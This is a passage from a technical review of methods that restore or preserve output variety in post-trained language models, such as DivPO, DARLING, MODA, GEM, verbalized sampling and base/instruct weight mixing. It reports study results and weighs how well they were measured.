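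r(z) + β · [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].

The second term is a bonus for rarity that exactly cancels π_ref(y) in the Gibbs formula. Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. With β at 0.1, the rare solution (2%) in the earlier example would earn 1.27 instead of 1. The optimum would then give the common solution (30%) and the rare one about 50% each, instead of 94% and 6%.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Two limits seem to follow from the formula. An excellent answer gets no more probability than one that barely passes the threshold, so a low threshold would hurt quality. MARA also equalises probability across texts rather than ideas, so an idea with a thousand acceptable phrasings would get a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one.

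*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by the probability that the model currently gives it. Each answer's probability then becomes proportional to its reward, so ten correct answers with equal rewards would each get 10%. This works best when wrong answers get zero reward. If one answer had a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre answers had rewards of 0.1 each, the best answer would get only 9% of the probability.

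### Choosing unusual good answers

Developers using DPO often build preference pairs by sampling a pool of answers and taking the ones with the highest and lowest rewards. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss but uses the most unusual good answer as the preferred one and the most ordinary bad answer as the rejected one. A parameter ρ sets the cutoffs for good and bad as a percentage of the range of rewards in the pool.

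In an invented pool of names for a seaside café, the rewards run from 1 to 9. With ρ at 30%, a good answer needs a reward of at least 6.6 and a bad one has at most 3.4.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Model's probability | Group |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The Salty Spoon | 9 | 20% | Good |
| Driftwood | 8.5 | 6% | Good |
| Low Tide Larder | 7.5 | 0.5% | Good |
| Café by the Sea | 4 | 12% | Neither |
| Seaside Café | 2 | 15% | Bad |
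| Fish Fish Fish | 1 | 0.1% | Bad |

Ordinary DPO would prefer The Salty Spoon to Fish Fish Fish, which reinforces an answer the model already gives often and suppresses one it hardly ever gives. DivPO would prefer Low Tide Larder to Seaside Café. The drawback is that the preferred answer has a lower reward, 7.5 instead of 9, and the gap widens as ρ rises. DivPO also seldom uses rare but terrible answers as the rejected example, so the model gets less training in avoiding them.

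Lanchantin and colleagues measured how unusual an answer is by its probability, by how common its words are in the pool, or by asking another language model. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent people with a first name, a home city and a job. In 10,000 attempts, the original model named more than a tenth of its people Astrid. The table shows the number of different names, cities and jobs, each as a share of the valid descriptions and then averaged. The models in the last two rows trained on fresh samples of their own answers.

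| Model | Different values | Valid descriptions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| After DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| After DivPO, by word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% |

DivPO's gain over the original model is larger than it looks, because the original model produced fewer than half as many valid descriptions and repeats are less common in a smaller sample. But the training reward checked only the format, so the test doesn't show whether the invented people are plausible as a population. A marketing team might prefer a list with a realistic number of nurses to one in which almost everybody has a different job.

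The second task was to list five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", "witness" appeared in 11 of DPO's 16 lists, while DivPO's most frequent word appeared in five.

Much of that gain disappeared in full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues gave the word lists to the original Llama model and had it write a paragraph from each. Stories from DivPO's lists contained 15% more distinct words than stories from DPO's, at slightly lower quality. With ρ at 50%, they contained 30% more, and quality fell further. These figures measure wording, so they don't show how many of the plots differed.

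### Rewards for novelty

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend ordinary RLHF with a bonus for unfamiliar text. A small network learns to predict the reference model's internal state after the next token, and its prediction error measures novelty. The error shrinks as the network trains on more similar text, so the bonus for any one kind of text fades. There is no bonus for a token that the model already ranked as most likely.

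They tested the method on the same kind of Reddit summaries Kirk and colleagues used, with ten summaries of each post. In the table, a higher share of distinct n-grams means more varied wording, and a higher similarity score means the summaries are closer in meaning.

| Model | Distinct n-grams: SFT | RLHF | RLHF with curiosity | Similarity: SFT | RLHF | RLHF with curiosity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
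| Gemma 2B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The first two columns of each group show Kirk and colleagues' comparison repeated on four newer models. In all four, the RLHF stage made summaries of the same post much more alike, which is some of the clearest evidence that RLHF itself can narrow outputs after SFT.

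The curiosity bonus recovered between 8% and 51% of the lost variety in wording, but only 6% to 18% of the lost variety in meaning. This is unsurprising, because the method rewards unexpected tokens, and a model can produce those by rephrasing. Reward scores were at least as high as with ordinary RLHF in all four models. However, the scores came from the reward model used in training, so they are weak evidence of how people would judge the summaries.

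Sun and colleagues also tested an older approach that adds similarity scores directly to the reward. In three of the four models, it made summaries of the same post closer in meaning to one another than ordinary RLHF did.

### Rewards for quality and difference together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, reward differences in meaning. Their method, DARLING, samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses a classifier to decide which ones say essentially the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is

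quality × diversity (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1).

If two of four jokes about programming make the same pun on "bug", each of those two differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining two differ from all the others, so each has a diversity of 1. Adding quality and diversity would require choosing a weight for diversity, because the two scores are on different scales. Multiplying them avoids this, but it also means that a good but common answer can score lower than a mediocre rare one.

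Tianjian Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chatbot prompts. The table shows the number of different answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, the length-adjusted win rate on a general test of chatbot quality, and a rating for creative writing.

| Model | Different answers | Win rate | Creative writing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| After ordinary GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
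| After DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | 639 |
| After DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| After ordinary GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1261 |
| After DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1531 |

The gain in quality is the most striking result, because adding a second objective normally makes a model slightly worse at the first. Tianjian Li and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, since a model that keeps trying different answers finds better ones for training to reinforce. They also report higher pass@1 and pass@k in competition maths, where a program checked the answers.

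The gain in variety is harder to interpret. DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses for scoring, so the training reward was close to the test. One printed example also shows a drawback that neither score measures. A user asks for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model replied "Amazon" four times. The DARLING model named three different shops in four replies, but each reply included several lines of unwanted reasoning.

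### One model with numbered roles

Varied answers are a disadvantage when a question has one right answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MODA, a method that lets the user turn variety on and off. During training, the system prompt assigns the model one of six roles, identified only by number. The model answers the same question in each role, and each answer earns a bonus that grows with its distance from the nearest of the other five. Using the nearest answer rather than the average prevents one unusual answer from raising the bonus for all six.

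Only answers above a quality threshold can earn the bonus. Each prompt has its own threshold, based on a reward model's scores for five answers by the original model. Further penalties discourage very long answers, changes of language and mentions of the role. Leaving the role out of the prompt returns the model to its standard mode.

The table shows results for Qwen3 8B with its written reasoning off and on. Distance is the average distance between embeddings of answers to Jiang and colleagues' open-ended questions. Accuracy is the average over seven standard benchmarks, and quality is the NoveltyBench score.

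| Model | Distance | Accuracy | Quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning off, original | 0.132 | 62.9% | 4.58 |
| Reasoning off, DARLING (its own recipe) | 0.185 | 62.7% | 4.00 |
| Reasoning off, DivPO | 0.274 | 66.2% | 4.87 |
| Reasoning off, MODA | 0.482 | 73.2% | 5.47 |
| Reasoning on, original | 0.136 | 75.8% | 4.90 |
| Reasoning on, DivPO | 0.200 | 71.7% | 5.06 |
| Reasoning on, MODA | 0.909 | 76.8% | 3.39 |

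With reasoning off, MODA had the best result in every column. Over 80% of its gain in accuracy came from two of the seven benchmarks, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, where the original model had scored unusually low, so part of the gain may come from better answer formatting. The trained model's answers were 77% further apart than those of an untrained model with the same role prompts, so the numbered roles alone don't explain the gain in variety.

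With reasoning on, the result looks worse. A distance of 0.909 means an average similarity of 0.09, which is lower than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for randomly paired answers. Similarities from different embedding models can't be compared exactly, but answers to the same question should hardly ever be that far apart. The fall in quality from 4.90 to 3.39 also suggests a problem. The study still presents this setting as a gain in both diversity and quality, because it measures quality by benchmark accuracy in standard mode instead of rating the varied answers themselves.

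The printed examples show a milder version of the problem. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles each gave a different book, but four of the titles contained the letters "night". One of those four was *The Night Fire*, a crime novel that fits the question poorly.

MODA also made little difference on one scientific task, where the model proposes a title and abstract for a future paper based on earlier work. With reasoning off, the distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell slightly.

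### Larger models and narrower data

All of these methods change preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, but SFT often narrows a model's outputs before either begins. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that this narrowing tends to increase with model size. They asked base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion weights) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) for stories that begin "Once upon a time". They used a language model to label each story's main character, location, genre and five other features, and calculated the entropy of the labels.

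Stories became more varied with model size in base models but less varied in instruct models. Asking instruct models for several stories at once increased variety, but never to the level of their base models. Springer and colleagues think post-training reduces variety more in larger models because they fit the post-training data more closely. In their own SFT runs, output was less varied when models fit held-out examples better, and also when they were trained on more examples.

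In a controlled experiment, a model with 2.5 billion weights was trained on sets of about 200,000 short stories, each set limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the model's outputs covered a wider range of topics when the training set did. Results from the Olmo 3 branches had suggested the same link, but those branches differed in more than one factor at a time.

One remedy separates what the model says from how it says it. During pretraining, short tags before each passage state its topic, setting, characters and similar features. The SFT examples also have tags, but training ignores the model's errors in predicting them. The model learns how to write a good answer for given tags without learning which tags are common in the SFT data. When a user asks for a story, the model first generates tags, such as a location in Baghdad, and then writes a story to match.

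| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The numbers are entropies of the story labels. The paper's claim of six times less collapse applies to the largest model, while tags only about halved the collapse in the middle one. Tags barely lowered accuracy. The largest model averaged 62.3% over nine benchmarks with tags and 62.4% without, and it scored a point higher in school maths with them.

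The main drawback is that the tags must be present during pretraining. When Springer and colleagues added them only at the SFT stage, variety stayed close to that of ordinary SFT, so developers can't apply the method to an existing model. The models they tested were also small, and none went through preference optimisation.

GEM is easier to adopt, since it changes only the SFT loss. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two faults in the usual loss. It lowers the probability of every token except the one in the example, and it never stops doing so. If the example is "I like coffee", each pass makes "tea" less likely, although "tea" is also a good way to end the sentence.

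If four tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the third is the one in the training example, the usual loss changes their logits in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. In its simplest form, GEM lowers only the first token's logit, because that token is currently the most likely, and raises the third's. It stops once the third token is the most likely. The full method uses a softer rule, with a setting that ranges from this simple version to the usual loss.

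Ziniu Li and colleagues tested GEM on models with 3 to 70 billion weights. With repeated sampling, Llama 3.1 8B scored 5 points higher in chat and 8 points higher in programming after GEM than after ordinary SFT, and it often needed only half as many samples to match the ordinary result. GEM also reduced the loss of existing skills by 83%. The early stop is risky because a token can be the most likely with a probability of only 35%, and if most of the alternatives are mistakes, a user who samples at a temperature of 1 will often get one. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a different loss function with an adjustable balance between the quality and variety of outputs.

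Developers can also train on tasks with no single correct output. Sorensen and colleagues' *Spectrum Tuning* documented the poor steerability of released instruct models. It also post-trains models on a large collection of such tasks, including varied human judgements and random draws from numerical distributions. The model learns to infer the right spread of answers from examples in the prompt. This addresses steerability more directly than a general reward for variety, since the right amount of variety differs between prompts.

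### Setting the share of each perspective

For contested questions, more variety isn't always better. A developer may want two reasonable positions to appear about equally often, and a third hardly at all. Dierking and colleagues let the developer state such a target and add a penalty for missing it:

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − c · KL(p ‖ q).

Here p is the share of the model's answers that express each perspective, q is the target, and c is the weight of the new penalty. They prove that the best share for a perspective s is

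p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β+c)) · q(s)^(c/(β+c)),

a compromise between what ordinary RLHF would produce and the target. If RLHF alone would take one side 98% of the time and the target is an even split, a c equal to β brings that side down to 87.5%, and a c nine times as large brings it down to 60%. A perspective with a place in the target never disappears completely, however small β becomes, though a large difference in reward can still make it rare.

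Within each perspective, the answers keep the same proportions as under RLHF. The method could therefore balance two opinions evenly but use a single stock wording for each.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to decide which prompts raise the issue and another to place several sampled answers on a scale between the two sides. It pools the ratings across all those prompts before comparing them with the target. A model could therefore meet the target by always favouring the individual in questions about work and the group in questions about family. Dierking and colleagues defend pooling by arguing that answers across a population of prompts matter more than repeated answers to one prompt, but a user who asks only about work could still get answers that always favour the individual.

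In a preliminary test with Llama 3 8B, researchers rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target for another. In both settings they tried, the rewarded side came to dominate the first dimension, and answers on the second moved closer to the target. They left open whether the method also preserves steerability.

### Different kinds of variety, and later fine-tuning

These methods preserve different kinds of variety. The curiosity bonus mostly restores variety in wording. DARLING and MODA reward differences in meaning, and Springer and colleagues' tags preserve the range of characters, settings and subjects. Only stance-distribution matching controls which viewpoints appear and how often. A teacher who wants thirty different essay plans would therefore need a different method from a polling company that wants a realistic split of opinion.

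There is only indirect evidence that these changes lead models to try more varied solution methods. Soft Preference Learning, DARLING and GEM all improved the results of repeated sampling, but a higher pass@k doesn't show that a model tried different approaches. Slocum and colleagues also counted distinct final solutions, and found that 30% to 40% of the DPO model's solutions were repeats after 128 attempts. If solutions are counted as different only when their final answers differ, the count misses different proofs of the same result and can include the same method twice because of arithmetic errors.

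Rankings of the methods are unreliable too. In DARLING's own study, which used Llama models, it clearly beat DivPO. When both were retrained on Qwen3 with reasoning off for the MODA study, the result depended on DARLING's training data. Trained on the kind of prompts used in its own study, DARLING did worse than DivPO in average variety, accuracy and NoveltyBench quality. Trained on MODA's mix of prompts, it beat DivPO in average variety and NoveltyBench quality, but its accuracy fell further behind. The two studies also used different models, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

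None of these results shows that a model with more varied outputs is easier to fine-tune afterwards. Ziniu Li and colleagues wanted GEM to leave more variety for later reinforcement learning, but the 83% reduction is in old skills lost during SFT and doesn't measure how well the model learns new ones afterwards. DARLING's gains in maths suggest that variety can help a model learn within a single training run, which fits the argument that reinforcement learning needs answers with different rewards.

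Later training might undo a gain in variety. When Springer and colleagues' largest model wrote stories without first generating tags, its entropy fell from 8.30 to 7.01, close to the 6.88 of ordinary SFT. A customer who fine-tuned such a model on plain questions and answers could teach it to skip the tags, which would remove most of that gain.

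## What can be recovered after training is finished?

Most language model users can't retrain the model, but they can often get more variety by changing the request. A model that answers "oak" whenever someone asks for a tree can usually list twenty trees if asked. Developers with the weights can also bring back some of the base model's behaviour without further training.

### Asking for several answers at once

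*Verbalized Sampling*, which traces narrow outputs partly to raters' preference for familiar text, proposes a prompt that works with any chatbot. The prompt asks for several answers, usually five, each with a probability, and tells the model to sample them from the full distribution. The user or a program then picks one at random, either weighted by the stated probabilities or with equal chances. A stricter version asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10, and lowering that limit makes the answers more varied.

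In one example, when a model was asked five times for a joke about cars, it told the same one each time, in which the car got a flat tyre because it ran over a fork in the road. With the new prompt, it told five different jokes, including one about a sheep that drives a "Lamb-orghini".

The table averages the paper's results for nine models from 2024 and 2025. Diversity is the average embedding distance, as a percentage. A language model rated quality.

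| Prompt | Poems: diversity | Poems: quality | Stories: diversity | Stories: quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 61.9 | 22.3 | 59.7 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 61.2 | 29.6 | 56.9 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 61.0 | 34.7 | 56.5 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 64.7 | 38.2 | 57.4 |

Asking for five answers with probabilities raised diversity by 92% for poems and 56% for stories. Asking for five answers without probabilities achieved about 60% to 65% of that gain. Human raters also scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Adding probabilities clearly helped for poems, raising the score from 2.07 to 2.39. For jokes, the list alone raised the score from 1.83 to 2.93, and probabilities added only 0.08.

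Based on two pairs of models, the paper reports that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. With the standard prompt on poems, the larger model gained more in only one pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 14.8 points and the smaller Flash gained 6.2, but GPT-4.1 gained 4.6 and its mini version gained 6.4. When the models reasoned first, both larger models gained more than twice as much as their smaller versions.

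Another test used the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 checkpoints. When the prompt asked for one poem at a time, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30%, so about two-thirds of the base model's diversity could still be recovered after preference training.

The extra variety can also help train other models. Researchers had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths questions with each prompt, then fine-tuned three small Qwen models on the questions, with solutions written by another model. Before training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests. Their average fell to 30.6% with questions written one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with questions from lists and 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling.

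The paper's explanation is that a narrowed model still gives its most likely reply, but that reply depends on the request. The most likely reply to a request for a US state may be California, while the most likely reply to a request for five states with probabilities is a list of five states. Under the extreme assumption that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the paper proves that a list with probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution, while a plain list can at best give each item an equal chance.

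The proof doesn't show that the stated probabilities will be right. In one encouraging check, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities for the 50 states, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12). But the writing tests counted every text on the list regardless of its stated probability, so the advantage over plain lists in those tests must come from how the request changes what the model writes.

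The same assumption also implies a limit, because if a model always returned the same five jokes, a thousand requests would still produce only five. Long lists help, but quality drops if the lists get too long.

### Do the probabilities help?

Later tests suggest that asking for several answers helps, but that asking for their probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 92.8% for the plain request and 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. Most of that gap came from where the instruction was placed. The plain request's coverage was only 76.3% when it was in the system prompt, where the original verbalized sampling instruction goes.

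In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and counted variety only among answers close to or above the model's usual quality. Plain lists often beat all the earlier methods they tried, including verbalized sampling. They suggest this is because they tuned the length of the lists and sampled as many as 512 answers per prompt, whereas earlier work sampled about 8 to 32.

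The paper's own method has a program make the random choices instead of the model. For a story, the model first names the decisions that will shape it, such as the setting and the main character. It lists options for the first decision, and the program picks one at random. The model then lists options for the next decision that fit the first choice, and so on until it writes the story. With Opus 4.8 on everyday chatbot questions, about 55 answers from this method were as varied as 256 from lists. However, each answer takes several rounds of listing, so computation falls by less than the number of answers does. The program also gives every option an equal chance, which would distort a simulated population.

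Stated probabilities seem most useful for simulating populations. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people across many experiments, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to state the distribution of people's answers, and also ran it ten times on each question. On text experiments, the median divergence from the human answers was 0.11 for the stated distributions and 0.29 for the repeated runs. Ten runs estimate a distribution only roughly, so part of this gap would appear even if the model answered exactly as people do. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) collected 300 single choices of travel destination per setting and still got a degenerate distribution, while asking once for the whole distribution produced a detailed one.

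A detailed distribution can still be wrong. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) cites a finding by Yamin and colleagues that models' stated probabilities diverge from the choices they make. A researcher who uses stated probabilities therefore needs some human data to check them against.

### Why switching off reasoning did not help

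Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3's Think models without written reasoning and concluded that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone" (inference time is when the model is in use). On stories, for example, skipping the reasoning recovered only about 14% of the variety in meaning that training had removed.

This finding is compatible with the gains from prompting. A model that skips its reasoning still gives one answer per request, and each request draws from the same narrow distribution. When a model writes a list, its earlier answers are part of its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Both results make sense if training makes one answer dominant but leaves the others in the weights.

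Karouzos and colleagues are probably right that the collapse in variety is in the weights, but their conclusion about inference is too broad. Geng and colleagues found that their method produced more variety as models got better at following instructions, even as token entropy fell. Running list prompts on the same Olmo 3 checkpoints would test this directly.

Changing the reasoning may also work better than removing it. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model reason in a mix of languages raises the maximum variety that repeated sampling can reach.

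### Bringing back the base model

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, run the base and instruct models side by side. In their method, conformative decoding, the instruct model first selects the smallest set of next tokens that covers 95% of its probability. Each token in that set then gets the score

γ · log p_instruct + (1 − γ) · log p_base,

and the software converts the scores back to probabilities. Suppose the instruct model gives three tokens 90%, 8% and 2%, and the base model gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The third token drops out. With γ at 0.5, the first two end up at 77% and 23%, compared with 92% and 8% without the base model. The base model can make the instruct model's second choice more likely, but it can't restore a token that the instruct model has nearly eliminated.

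Peeperkorn and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model wrote 50 stories for each of 53 prompts. Stories for the same prompt became more varied for four of the models, and quality held steady on an automatic measure of how closely the stories resembled human ones. The wording of the fifth model's stories, from Llama 3.1 8B, became less varied. Peeperkorn and colleagues describe the gains as modest. They also write that a higher γ would add variety, but in their formula a higher γ favours the instruct model, so lowering it should add variety.

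The same study found a simpler way to get some variety back. Instruct models generally wrote more varied stories when they continued plain text than when the request came in a chat template. This fits Yun and colleagues' argument about chat templates. The method only works if the user controls the exact input, which chat services usually don't allow.

Running two models costs more than running one. A developer can avoid this by mixing their weights into a single model:

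W_mix = W_base + λ · (W_instruct − W_base).

Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the instruct model. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.54 in the instruct model, a λ of 0.5 sets it to 0.52.

*Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this technique, known as partial adaptation, on 18 models with nine values of λ. It measured few-shot learning on 21 language tasks, such as classification and extracting answers from a text, and how often a model's open-ended answers beat GPT-4's, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last column shows how many percentage points the mix with the best few-shot results lost on the GPT-4 comparison, relative to the instruct model.

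| Model | Base | Instruct | Best mix | λ | Change in win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 | −5.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |

A mix of the base and instruct versions beat both of them for 17 of the 18 models, and for the other model the base version was best. The gains were small, at most 2.5 points over the better of the two versions. İrsoy and colleagues also chose each λ using the same scores they report, so the gain on a new task would probably be smaller. Without mixing, the base version was better at few-shot learning for nine models and the instruct version for the other nine, which is further evidence against a general loss of this ability in post-training.

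A developer can avoid the largest losses in the table. With λ at 0.625, Llama 3 70B's win rate fell by at most 1% in relative terms, and its few-shot score was 4.9% higher than the instruct model's.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) measures variety, which İrsoy and colleagues didn't do. Its method replaces one continuous block of an instruct model's layers with the base model's layers. To choose the block, Zhang and colleagues ask for random digits and letters within a range, then pick the block that gives the most even spread of answers while keeping at least 90% of the instruct model's probability on valid ones. The search takes an hour or less on one GPU. For Llama 3.1 8B, it selected six layers in the middle of the model.

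Zhang and colleagues report substantially more variety with little loss of quality in creative writing, open-ended questions and maths. They report further gains from combining the method with diversity prompts. When they mixed all the weights instead, they used the same test to select a mix for Llama 3.1 8B that was 85% base model. İrsoy and colleagues' best few-shot mix for that model was only 37.5% base, so the right mix depends on what the developer wants to recover.

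Mixing may also help later training, as when Liu and colleagues repaired an over-trained model before reinforcement learning. But it could weaken safety training, and neither İrsoy and colleagues' few-shot tasks nor the digit test would detect that effect.

### Adding chat ability to a retrained base model

A developer who wants a chatbot in a new language can train the base model on text in that language and then add what post-training changed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, use the formula

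new chat weights = retrained base weights + (chat weights − original base weights).

The part in brackets is the chat vector. The sum is the same as in *Shadow-FT*, but Huang and colleagues teach the base model a language from billions of tokens of raw text instead of a few thousand examples.

They trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and had GPT-4 score the answers to 80 questions out of 10.

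| Training | Score |
|---|---:|
| Base model, Chinese text, SFT | 6.13 |
| Chat model, Chinese text, SFT | 6.46 |
| Base model, Chinese text, chat vector | 7.03 |
| Base model, Chinese text, SFT, chat vector | 7.37 |

The second and fourth rows are the fairest comparison because both models had the same Chinese training and contain Llama 2's chat training. Adding the chat training at the end worked better than training the chat model further on Chinese, and it preserved more safety. On prompts about insults, the base model with SFT but no chat vector gave unsafe answers 66% of the time, the retrained chat model 13%, and the model in the last row 7.5%.

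Adding the vector can also make a model revert to its original language. When Huang and colleagues added it to a different Chinese version of Llama, only 21% of the answers to safety prompts were in Chinese. Adding only half the vector fixed this, and the answers stayed good if the model had also been through SFT in Chinese. Without that SFT, halving the vector cut the score from 7.07 to 4.61. A developer therefore has to test the vector at several strengths.

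More recently, in *DIPLomA*, Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi train the base model on a new language, mixing in English text to limit forgetting, and then add the weight difference between the original instruct and base models. They tested this on Basque, Welsh and Swahili. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* introduces ElChat, which needs no base model. ElChat trains the chat model directly on the new language and then restores information from the original chat model. It reportedly keeps English, chat and instruction-following skills better than Chat Vector does.

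### Choosing where to start

The best starting point depends on what the model needs to learn and which weights are available. Many developers release only a post-trained model, and many models can be used only through an online service.

| Approach | Access needed | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Any chatbot | More variety, or a view the model already knows |
| Light tuning of the instruct model | Its weights, or a fine-tuning service | A modest change to a working assistant |
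| Tuning the base model | Base weights | One narrow task with plenty of examples |
| Transferring a weight change | Matching base and instruct weights | New subject matter or a new language |

Prompting should come first because it takes little effort and is easy to reverse. The evidence for it covers many models, including recent closed ones, but concerns only the variety of outputs. A longer list of answers won't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Asking for a plain list is a sensible first attempt, and asking for a probability with each answer is worthwhile when the proportions matter.

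Light tuning suits an assistant that already does most of the job, and a few hundred examples can be enough, as in Guerra and colleagues' drilling study. But a few updates can do serious damage, so light tuning means using a low learning rate, stopping early, and testing other skills and safety before and after. If a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning is often safer, since it caused far less forgetting than SFT in Chen and colleagues' comparison. If the tuned model stops following requests for another view, a little training on recognising that view may restore its ability to follow them.

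For a single narrow task with thousands of examples, it may hardly matter which model the developer starts from, as in *LoRA Land*. The base model is then a reasonable choice for a classifier or a database tool, but a poor one for a public chatbot, because the developer would have to add conversation skills and safety training from scratch.

Transferring a weight change has worked best when the new material is raw text, as in *Chat Vector* and Guerra and colleagues' work with drilling reports. Results are mixed for small sets of worked examples, as tests of *Shadow-FT* showed. A developer who has both the base and instruct weights can try the transfer and light tuning on a small sample, and should keep the original instruct model if neither beats it.
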